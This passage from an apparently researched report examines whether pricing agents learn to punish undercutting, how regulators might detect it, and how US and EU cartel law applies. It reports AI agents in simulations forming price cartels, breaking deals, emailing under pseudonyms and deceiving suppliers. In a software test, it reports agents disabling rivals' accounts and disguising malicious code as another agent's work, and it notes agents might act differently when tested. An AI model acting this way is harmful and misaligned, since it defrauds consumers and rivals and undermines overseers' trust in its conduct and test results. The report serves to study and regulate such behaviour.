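Fish and colleagues also estimated how GPT-4 agents adjusted to each other's prices after round 100. With P1, if a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower on average, and some of that reduction carried over into later rounds. With P2, the response was about a fifth as large and statistically weak. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

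The response looks too small to deter a price cut. In the same market, a firm that cared only about current profit would answer a cut of 0.10 by lowering its own price by 0.03 to 0.04, and a Q-learning rival in the second October 2026 audit lowered its price by 0.13. If two firms have settled on a price of 1.78 and one cuts to 1.62 for a single round, the firm that cut gains about 0.03 in that round. If its rival responds as the P1 estimates imply, it loses about 0.017 over all later rounds, so the cut is profitable.

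This calculation is rough because the estimates are uncertain and come mostly from ordinary price changes. An agent might react much more strongly to a sudden large cut. Still, the estimates show retaliation in the sense used here, but don't establish punishment.

When one firm used P1 and the other P2, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agent priced lower than it would have against another P1 agent, but not low enough to remove its rival's advantage.

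### Four models in one market

Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* provides a broader test with newer models. Four firms compete in the standard market, where having four firms lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents saw the last 20 rounds and kept short notes, and they couldn't communicate. Each of eleven combinations of models played 20 sessions of 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds:

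| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% |
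| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for four GPT firms is negative because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed hard. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices, although profits were close to the competitive level when all four firms used different models.

Gemini acted as the price leader. It always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of any model, and markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. The firms that undercut Gemini earned more than it did. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit gain of 87 percent, compared with 59 percent for the Gemini firms. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini in markets they shared.

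Retaliation should have made this undercutting unprofitable, but the agents mostly stopped retaliating once prices had settled:

| Model | Opening price | Cut its price after a new undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut its price after a new undercut, rounds 31–200 | Notes mentioning a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT | 1.87 on average | 23% | 30% | 4% |
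| DeepSeek | 2.74 on average | 63% | 31% | 53% |

Lee also reports how often a firm's price was within two cents of its rival's in the round after the rival undercut it. For Claude in the later rounds, this happened 59 percent of the time, while the firm cut its own price 18 percent of the time. Many of these apparent matches must therefore have involved no price cut by the firm. Its price may already have been within two cents of the rival's, or the rival may have raised its own price again.

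Mentions of price wars in the notes don't go with high prices either. DeepSeek mentioned price wars most often, but four DeepSeek firms ended up near the Nash price in half of their sessions. Claude rarely mentioned them and kept prices high. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was in one. Lee treats all such notes as descriptions, since the reasons a model gives may differ from what produced its choice.

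In four sessions, all four Gemini firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the Nash profit. A firm that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would have earned about 0.54 in that round, roughly sixteen times as much. No plausible price war could have made the cut unprofitable, because the firms would have earned more even under permanent competition than by staying at 3.00. The firms had stopped experimenting, much like some of the learning agents that keep prices high without punishment.

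*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) paired language models with conventional pricing algorithms. Prices ranged from near the Nash level to far above it, depending on the type of opponent. With only two to six runs per pairing, the results support a rough ranking of opponents but not precise price levels.

### When agents can talk

The agents described so far could communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight profit-maximising agents had the same wholesale costs. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate.

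In that remark, the agent points out that a price war would be costly for everyone, including itself. It doesn't say it would start one if a rival cut its price, so the remark is a reason to cooperate and a threat only in a loose sense.

Anthropic says the agents still colluded after it removed all direct communication, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. Firms selling identical products also charge identical prices when they compete fiercely, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name.

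Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives agents more freedom in its simulated vending-machine business. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in one such test. Its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels but less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

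Agents in these tests readily made agreements and broke them. In a July 2026 test described by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50 each. After its rivals agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) identifies the rivals as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and reports that they emailed each other under pseudonyms.

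TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals.

The agents often betrayed each other, which suggests that any punishment they expected was too weak to deter them. The best-known messages from these tests are offers and promises, and the resulting agreements are explicit cartels rather than tacit collusion.

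A June 2026 test came closer to coercion. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." An agent in that position could punish a disobedient rival by cutting off its supplies, but the stated plan was to gain control and didn't include a warning to the rival.

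Newer models don't necessarily collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels in four competitive games, although all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that these models wouldn't collude in other circumstances.

### Sabotage between software agents

Anthropic's account also describes sabotage in a separate experiment that did not involve prices. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes, each up to four hours long, for every model it tested.

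All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

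These agents retaliated in the everyday sense by attacking rivals that had interfered with their work. But locking a rival out stops it from acting, whatever it expects to happen next, while punishment works by making an action unprofitable for a rival that could still choose it. The disguises also fit deterrence poorly, since a rival that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't learn which actions to avoid.

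Mythos Preview weighed the use of force beforehand. It considered revoking the others' access, noted that this could harm real colleagues, and compared it with an endless conflict that would leave the shared program unusable. This was planning, but its purpose was to end the conflict.

### Four grades of evidence

Sorting these observations by how close they come to a threat gives the following picture:

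| Behaviour | Where it has appeared | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering a price after a rival's cut | GPT-4 agents, and all four models in Lee's markets | The response is often weak or absent, and undercutting can still pay |
| Writing about wanting to avoid a price war | GPT-4 agents | The notes may not be the reason for the high prices |
| Planning retaliation | GPT-4 agents that planned to undercut after a rival's cut; Claude agents that planned lockouts in the software test | The stated aims were to keep and test a price gap or to end a conflict, not to deter anyone |
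| Telling a rival that retaliation will follow | No clear case; the closest is the Claude agent's remark about price wars in Anthropic's pricing game | The remark describes a shared cost and commits nobody to retaliate |

The third row needs explanation. One GPT-4 agent with P2 wrote, "Continue with aggressive undercutting when the competitor's price drops". Read literally, this is a plan to retaliate. But the agent's stated aims were to keep its price well below the rival's and to collect data on how much undercutting worked best. Both are reasons to undercut even if the purpose isn't to punish the rival.

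All of these observations come from simulations. Anthropic says a behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the software test, but that behaviour involved conflicting instructions, not prices. In an earlier real-world trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 set the prices in a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was the only AI-run shop in the trial, so Claude had no rival agent to punish.

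### Which conditions hold for deployed agents?

The pricing results depend on repetition, visible actions, memory and, for Q-learning, joint training. Deployed agents meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Agents that price petrol, flights or online goods face the same rivals again and again. Lee recreates this by telling agents in the prompt that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. Many other agents do a single job, such as booking a trip or fixing a program. They may never meet the same counterpart again, and a counterpart that won't meet them again has little reason to fear punishment.

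The vending tests are repeated but have a known end. In standard theory, the threat of later punishment can't deter anyone in a round that everyone knows is the last, and cooperation can then break down in earlier rounds too. The stakes can also affect whether agents cooperate. *Andon Labs*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, describes a competitive test whose prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. An agent that needs to finish ahead of its rivals has a reason to undercut them even if its own profits fall along with theirs. Betrayals under such a prompt are weak evidence of how agents behave when they only have to earn a good profit.

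Prices are also unusually easy to observe. In the simulated markets, every agent sees every rival's exact price after each round. This is realistic for petrol stations that must publish their prices, but less so where customers receive personal offers or secret discounts. Outside pricing, an agent may not know who acted, as with the disguised code in Anthropic's software test. An agent that can't tell who broke an agreement may punish the wrong rival or nobody.

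**Memory** is easier to provide. A language model normally starts each call with no record of earlier ones, but the software around it can supply past prices and notes. Fish and colleagues say such memory is now standard in language-model agents. A GPT-4 agent pricing as a monopolist found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round. If a firm wipes its agent's memory, or replaces the agent with one that can't read the old data, its agent no longer has a record of who cut prices first.

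The Q-learning agents trained with one particular partner for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and their coordination largely collapsed when they were matched with new partners. Language models haven't trained together in the market, yet some of Lee's Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds. Copies of one model share their training, which may help them settle on the same price. But a shared origin isn't necessary, because markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms had the highest profit gain of all.

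A deployed language model's parameters typically stay fixed while it works, so its response to a price cut has to come from its earlier training, its prompt, and what it reads and writes during the job. It can't have acquired retaliation as the two-price Q-learning agents did, as a leftover from early training against the same partner. A firm can change the model's response by editing one sentence of the prompt or switching to a newer model, even if the market and its rivals stay the same.

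## How can learned punishment be detected?

To detect punishment, an investigator has to know how a firm's software would respond to a rival's price cut, even if no rival ever makes one. How much the investigator can learn depends on whether the firms' prices, sales records or software are available.

### Prices alone

High prices are weak evidence of punishment, because agents can reach supracompetitive prices without punishing anyone. An authority also rarely knows costs and demand well enough to calculate the Nash price to compare them with. Parallel price cuts are ambiguous too, because competing firms all lower their prices when a shared cost falls.

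Successful punishment is especially hard to detect because, if it deters every firm from undercutting, the price record contains no retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data show only how one group of algorithms behaves once play has settled, and several mechanisms could produce that behavior.

Prices can still help an authority decide where to look. A *screen* is a statistical test that flags suspicious markets for closer study. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest looking for prices that stay above the competitive benchmark, or for margins that are higher in more concentrated markets. They add that such tests may not show which firm's agent is responsible.

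Another standard screen looks for firms whose prices or bids move together more than costs and demand can explain, but it can flag honest firms too. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary pairs of bidders were strongly correlated in 24 days of auction data from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, a screen could flag only correlations above a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81, and collecting more data wouldn't lower that threshold.

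### Sales records and regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that doesn't require knowing how a rival would respond. They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals actually charged. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do.

The audit measures *calibrated regret*, another name for the swap regret in the theorem on collusion without threats. Let $p_t$ be the seller's price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ the quantity it would have sold at price $p$, and $c$ its cost per unit. A replacement rule $\sigma$ names a substitute for each price, and regret is the average gain from the best such rule:

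$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

The regret calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores any price war that a cut would have caused. Two firms that keep their prices high only because retaliation would make a cut unprofitable therefore have high regret, and an auditor can detect them without observing any retaliation.

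In the market with only two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, suppose a seller with a cost of 1 charges the high price with probability 0.9 and the low one otherwise, while its rival always charges 1.925. The seller earns 0.3375 at the high price and 0.3679 at the low one. Replacing every high price with the low one would have gained 0.0304 in nine rounds out of ten, so its calibrated regret is about 0.027 per round.

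The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. To estimate sales at one price, the auditor divides the sales in each round at that price by the probability of charging it, counts rounds at the other price as zero, and averages over all rounds. For example, the seller charges the low price in one round out of ten and sells 0.778 units when it does, so the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.778/0.1 = 0.778$. The seller therefore has to log its price, its sales and the probability it gave to every available price in each round.

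The authority then chooses a tolerated level of regret $r$, adds a margin of error to its estimate and passes the seller if the total is at most $2r$. With enough data, a seller passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if its true regret is at most $r$, and fails with at least that probability if its true regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost. If $r$ is 0.01 and the authority knows the cost, the seller in the example should fail.

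Enough data can mean a great deal. With $k$ prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a lowest probability of $\underline\pi$ for any price, the guarantee requires

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the example needs about 182 million rounds. With fewer than about 46 million, the margin of error alone exceeds 0.02, so even a perfectly competitive seller fails the audit. At one price a minute, 46 million rounds take 87 years. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) accept that the requirement is large and think the audit best suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

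### What the regret audit gets wrong

An authority that doesn't know a seller's cost has to use whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In the two-price example, a cost of 1.074 eliminates the regret because it makes both prices equally profitable. With a finer price grid, it takes a higher cost to explain the high price, because charging 1.925 against a rival at 1.925 is then optimal only at a cost of about 1.53. But for two firms that have settled at 1.78, the most common shared price in the 2020 Q-learning study, a cost of about 1.35 is enough to make that price optimal.

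The 2025 paper by Hartline and colleagues shows the same problem with Q-learning agents. Two agents with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the agent would pass or fail depending on which costs the authority considered plausible.

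Those agents had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have punished each other. A seller can fail the audit simply because it optimises badly. Hartline and his co-authors think this is acceptable, since good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has little reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable defence of the audit as a rule against high prices, but failing the audit still isn't evidence of punishment.

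The 2024 audit required sellers to give every price some chance of being charged. The 2025 version drops this requirement. If a seller never charges a price, the audit assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did use, or served the whole market if it used no lower price. This stops sellers from hiding a profitable price cut by never trying it. But an agent that always charges the Nash price would also fail if the authority knew its cost, because the audit assumes that a slightly lower price would have won every customer. To pass, the agent would have to experiment with lower prices.

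A simpler audit could compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but this would miss some collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognise customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. The seller would have earned more by replacing every 0.66 with 0.60, but not by switching to any single price. Calibrated regret detects this, and it would also detect the seller that used a fixed mix of prices in the theorem without threats.

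### Testing the software

Harrington proposed looking for reward-punishment behaviour in the software itself, either by reading the code or by feeding it invented market conditions and observing its prices. In a 2020 article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that authorities and courts can subpoena an algorithm and run it in a synthetic copy of the industry, which they can't do with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues think this could reduce the risk of accusing innocent firms.

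Hartline and colleagues are more sceptical of code review and testing. Code review is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. Testers can try only a small share of the conditions software might encounter, and a firm could design a program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

An easier approach would be to check what information an algorithm uses. Harrington suggested prohibiting algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices, but he proposed this only for the simple market in the Q-learning experiments, not for real markets. Courthoud found that even in that market, the rule would miss supracompetitive pricing.

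Courthoud used a more competitive version of the market with five prices and let each agent see only its own last price. Over 100 simulations, prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the rival couldn't see the cut and kept its own price high. But the agent that had cut its price lowered it further in the next round, lost profit, and then returned to the high price.

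Courthoud uses the term *self-punishment* for losses that an agent causes itself after a random price cut. Random choices rarely follow each other late in training, so the agent's own policy sets the next price. That price is unprofitably low, which lowers the recorded value of the cut, and the agent never learns that it could have kept undercutting without any response from its rival. Courthoud argues that this meets Harrington's definition of collusion, but it isn't punishment in the sense used here, because the rival doesn't retaliate. A forced-deviation test can therefore mislead if it records only that the deviator lost money and not whose price caused the loss.

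Courthoud proposes a retraining test instead. The tester freezes one agent's policy and makes the other explore and learn again from scratch. An agent retrained against a colluding partner learns to exploit it, but retraining didn't help when the frozen agent always charged the Nash price.

Real firms would be reluctant to run such a test because relearning is costly and all rivals would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud also tried retraining an agent on one firm's records, using the latest observed result of each price in each situation. The results were noisier. In the standard market, the retrained agent chose more competitive prices but didn't earn significantly more, probably because it had overfitted to the records.

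A more basic weakness of the retraining test is that it detects collusion only when a rival can exploit it. In the two-price market, a patient agent can't do better than cooperate against win-stay, lose-shift. Retraining would therefore show no gain, and the test would miss collusion between two agents whose punishment works perfectly.

### Mapping a frozen policy

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a screen that requires access to firms' policies but not to their code or training data. An authority records the next price each frozen policy would set in every possible state and draws an arrow from each state to the one that follows. It then looks for a bottleneck, a single state that many paths pass through on the way back to settled prices. In win-stay, lose-shift, the bottleneck is the state in which both firms charged the low price.

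The researchers first tested this in a market with three prices, where they knew all 101 equilibria. In every competitive equilibrium, all the other states led directly to the settled prices. In every fully collusive one, at least five of the eight other states led through the same bottleneck. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The size of the largest bottleneck correlated with the profit gain at 0.67.

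This screen doesn't require knowledge of costs, demand or the Nash price. But a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profits unexplained, and there is no established cut-off for a suspicious result. A bottleneck may also reflect an operational constraint, or an arbitrary response that the agent had no incentive to correct.

The screen also misses grim trigger, since prices never return to the high level after a deviation. Of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive in the three-price market, 27 were grim trigger. The screen doesn't work directly for agents that randomise or keep learning. The number of states can also be a problem: four firms with 15 prices and two rounds of memory have about 2.6 billion.

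### A testing procedure

With full access to the software, an authority could run the tests that researchers have used on simulated agents. It would first copy the agents, switch off learning and wait for prices to settle. For each pair, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their forced price changes from ten random starting points and recorded prices for 40 rounds afterwards. Together, the tests address different parts of the claim that agents punish:

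| Test | Result that supports punishment | Result that weakens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price, then to raise it | After a cut, the rival lowers its price more than current profit would justify, and this makes the cut unprofitable | The rival doesn't respond, or the loss comes from the deviator's own later prices |
| Play scripted opponents that undercut once, repeatedly or every other round | Each pattern earns the opponent less than keeping its price high | A simple pattern of undercutting pays |
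| Pair the agent with new partners | It still retaliates, and undercutting it still doesn't pay | The response disappears, so it belonged to the original pair |
| Repeat the tests with randomly filled tables | Trained agents impose much larger losses on a deviator | Random tables impose similar losses |
| Calculate the best possible deviation | No plan earns more than staying at the high price | Some plan does, so deterrence is incomplete |

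For the reasons given earlier, a similar response to a price rise doesn't establish whether agents have learned to punish. Neither does a collapse of coordination with new partners, since two agents may have learned to punish only each other. To find out what happens in the market, the authority has to test the agents that compete there, which may require software from several firms.

Testing whether the agents themselves punish requires a scripted opponent that undercuts them, unlike the audit's grim-trigger opponent. Starting prices also matter, because a grim-trigger opponent that starts from random prices can classify the first price it receives as a deviation and charge the Nash price forever, which makes it indistinguishable from an opponent that never cooperates.

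Comparisons with the random baseline should focus on the deviator's losses, because the audit found that even random tables usually return to their earlier prices. A tester can calculate the best deviation exactly only if the agent uses a small table. If the agent uses a neural network, the tester could train a new opponent against the frozen agent, but that opponent may miss the best deviation, so its profit is only a lower bound on what a deviator could earn.

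Even if an agent passes every test in the middle column, something other than retaliation may have kept prices high during learning. A more direct test would be to let the rival resume learning against two copies of the agent separately, one altered to ignore price cuts and one unchanged. If prices fell only against the altered copy, retaliation was probably keeping them high.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

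A language-model agent can write out its reasoning before it sets a price. If the reasoning mentions the risk of a price war, an investigator can test whether that risk affects the agent's prices. But the reasoning may be incomplete or wrong, and an agent can collude without calling it collusion.

Lee and Park tested nine language models in markets with two firms, and eight of those models in markets with three. They used software to extract claims about cause and effect from each model's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine", and compared these claims with statistical patterns in the prices. They also checked whether the prices set by models that wrote about competing or cooperating were consistent with what they wrote.

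With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gain, at 98 percent. It wrote openly about cooperating, but its account of what influenced its prices was the second least accurate of the nine models. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account and still had a profit gain of 56 percent, so an investigator who looked only for inaccurate reasoning would have missed it. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached 18 percent without using any cooperative language, so a search only for such language would have missed it.

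These results are about high prices, not punishment. Lee and Park's software could record that a model's text mentioned the risk of a price war, but their market data had no corresponding series to compare this with. They also classed a price as cooperative if it was above the rival's last price, which is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a price cut.

Lee and Park suggest presenting an agent with hypothetical moves by its rival to see whether its reasoning still matches its behaviour. To detect punishment, a tester could run the same round many times, with and without a rival's price cut in the history, and compare the agent's prices. This would measure retaliation. The test suggested earlier for the GPT-4 agents, which compares notes with and without a price war, would measure the effect of the written fear of one. But an agent that recognises the test might behave differently.

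### False alarms and missed cases

Because punishment may be rare, even a fairly accurate screen could mostly flag innocent firms. In an invented example, firms punish each other in 20 of 1,000 markets, and a screen catches 80 percent of these cases but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other markets. The screen flags 16 real cases and 49 false ones.

If the authority then tested the software in the flagged markets with the same accuracy, about 13 real cases and two or three false ones would remain, and seven real cases would have been missed. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic. Poor optimisation can cause a badly trained agent both to fail a regret audit and to respond erratically to a forced price cut.

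A false alarm at the screening stage leads to an investigation of the firm, while a false finding of punishment could lead to a penalty, so it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms in the first test than in the last. Combining different tests also reduces missed cases. For example, grim trigger can pass the retraining test and go undetected by the bottleneck screen, but a single forced price cut reveals it, because prices fall and never recover.

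## Does competition law reach learned punishment?

An authority could not establish two firms' liability under the main US and EU rules against cartels just by testing their pricing software and showing that each agent punishes the other for undercutting. Most economists would call that behavior collusion, but the rules prohibit agreements and similar coordination, and two agents can learn to punish each other without anyone having agreed to anything.

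### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US cartel law of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of joint action. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed several traditional descriptions of joint action, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Firms can reach such an agreement without stating it, and plaintiffs can prove it with circumstantial evidence. But if each firm decides independently to charge a high price, section 1 doesn't apply, even though customers pay more.

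Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some contact between the firms. In *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 case about the sugar industry, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not use direct or indirect contact to influence each other's conduct or reveal their own plans.

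Tacit collusion is therefore generally lawful in both places, though a tacit *agreement*, despite the similar name, is illegal in the United States. The Third Circuit explains that in a market with few sellers, each may hesitate to cut its price simply because the others would notice and cut theirs. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner pointed out that this would be hard to prohibit, because a court would have to order firms to ignore their rivals' likely reactions and so, in effect, to price irrationally.

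### Two firms whose agents learned separately

Suppose two firms each write their own Q-learning program. The firms never communicate, and the programs see only public prices. After learning in the market for a long time, both programs charge 1.78 and respond to any price cut with a short price war.

In the United States, a plaintiff can't prove an agreement just by showing that prices were high and moved together. Courts also look for *plus factors*, facts that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit names three types: a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the firms are watching each other.

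Proof of punishment can even help the defendants. If a rival's agent makes undercutting unprofitable, a firm that keeps its price high is acting in its own interest, so its behaviour doesn't imply an agreement. The 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would give the plaintiff a better argument, because it suggests that an agent that stays at the high price is usually forgoing profit. But the agent probably does so because it never learned a more profitable strategy, which isn't evidence of an agreement either.

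The answer changes if people coordinate the software. Two firms that agreed to install agents known to punish price cuts would have a common scheme, whatever the agents learned afterwards. Language-model agents are a harder case. Agents in Anthropic's pricing game sent each other messages about price floors that were close to the assurances courts look for. A court would still have to decide whether such messages count as the firm's own, and neither of the two appeals court rulings on pricing algorithms addresses that question.

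### Two rulings on hotel prices

Both rulings concern Cendyn's software, which recommends room rates to hotels. Guests sued Cendyn and the hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and trial courts dismissed both cases before the plaintiffs could obtain the companies' internal evidence. The appeals courts had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true and decide whether they were enough for a case to continue.

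| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Ninth Circuit, 15 August 2025 | Third Circuit, 29 July 2026 |
| Hotels | Las Vegas Strip | Atlantic City casino-hotels |
| Rivals' data the software allegedly used | Public prices | Non-public prices and occupancy |
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence helped to raise prices | The hotels agreed with each other to fix prices through the software |
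| Recommendations allegedly accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case can continue |

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a software licence is an agreement, but not that these licences restrained competition for hotel rooms. The hotels could reject the recommended prices and had as much reason to compete as before. The court compared Cendyn with a market research firm that advises several hotels, and held that a hotel may use such a service even if it knows its rivals do too. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) that this view differs from the US Justice Department's tougher position. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

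The ruling is narrow. The plaintiffs had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit said such an agreement would "undoubtedly" be illegal. The court also did not decide what would happen if the software shared hotels' confidential information, or if a firm gave an outside company binding control over its prices.

Software licences might offer another way to challenge learned punishment. The court in *Gibson* asked whether the terms or operation of the licences weakened the incentive to compete. If firms separately license software that learns to punish price cuts, its operation could weaken that incentive, because each firm would have less to gain from undercutting. No plaintiff in *Gibson* made this argument, and the court might answer that the retaliation comes from each firm's own pricing decisions and not from the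 licence. The argument also wouldn't apply to a firm that writes its own software, since there would be no licence to challenge.

In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current room prices and occupancy, and that the software used every participating hotel's data to recommend prices to all of them. Hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored hotels on how often they used them. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

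The Third Circuit found that these claims were enough to suggest a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with. It gave particular weight to the fact that the hotels had casinos. A casino-hotel with an empty room also loses a potential gambler, so falling occupancy should have led at least some hotels to cut their rates. The plaintiffs also alleged that a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that the company had led industry discussions on avoiding price wars.

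The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals wouldn't undercut them. The simulations suggest two other possible explanations. Separately trained agents can keep prices high because they have learned to retaliate, or because they haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. The hotels could raise such an explanation later in the case, though they would still have to address the alleged exchange of confidential data.

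Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2026) suggests that it could lead to Supreme Court review. The two rulings may conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts considered different claims and different allegations about data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that claims of an agreement between users can proceed if the software pools competitors' non-public information, and fail otherwise.

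That dividing line leaves out learned punishment, because an agent can retaliate using public prices alone. None of the Q-learning agents described earlier received its rival's confidential data. The Third Circuit quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, whose test is that if a man named Bob may not collect every firm's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Two firms whose agents learned separately have no such intermediary.

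### RealPage and the state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and several governments have accused it of helping landlords fix prices, and these cases also concern shared software. By late 2025 the company had entered a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, to resolve a federal antitrust investigation, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).

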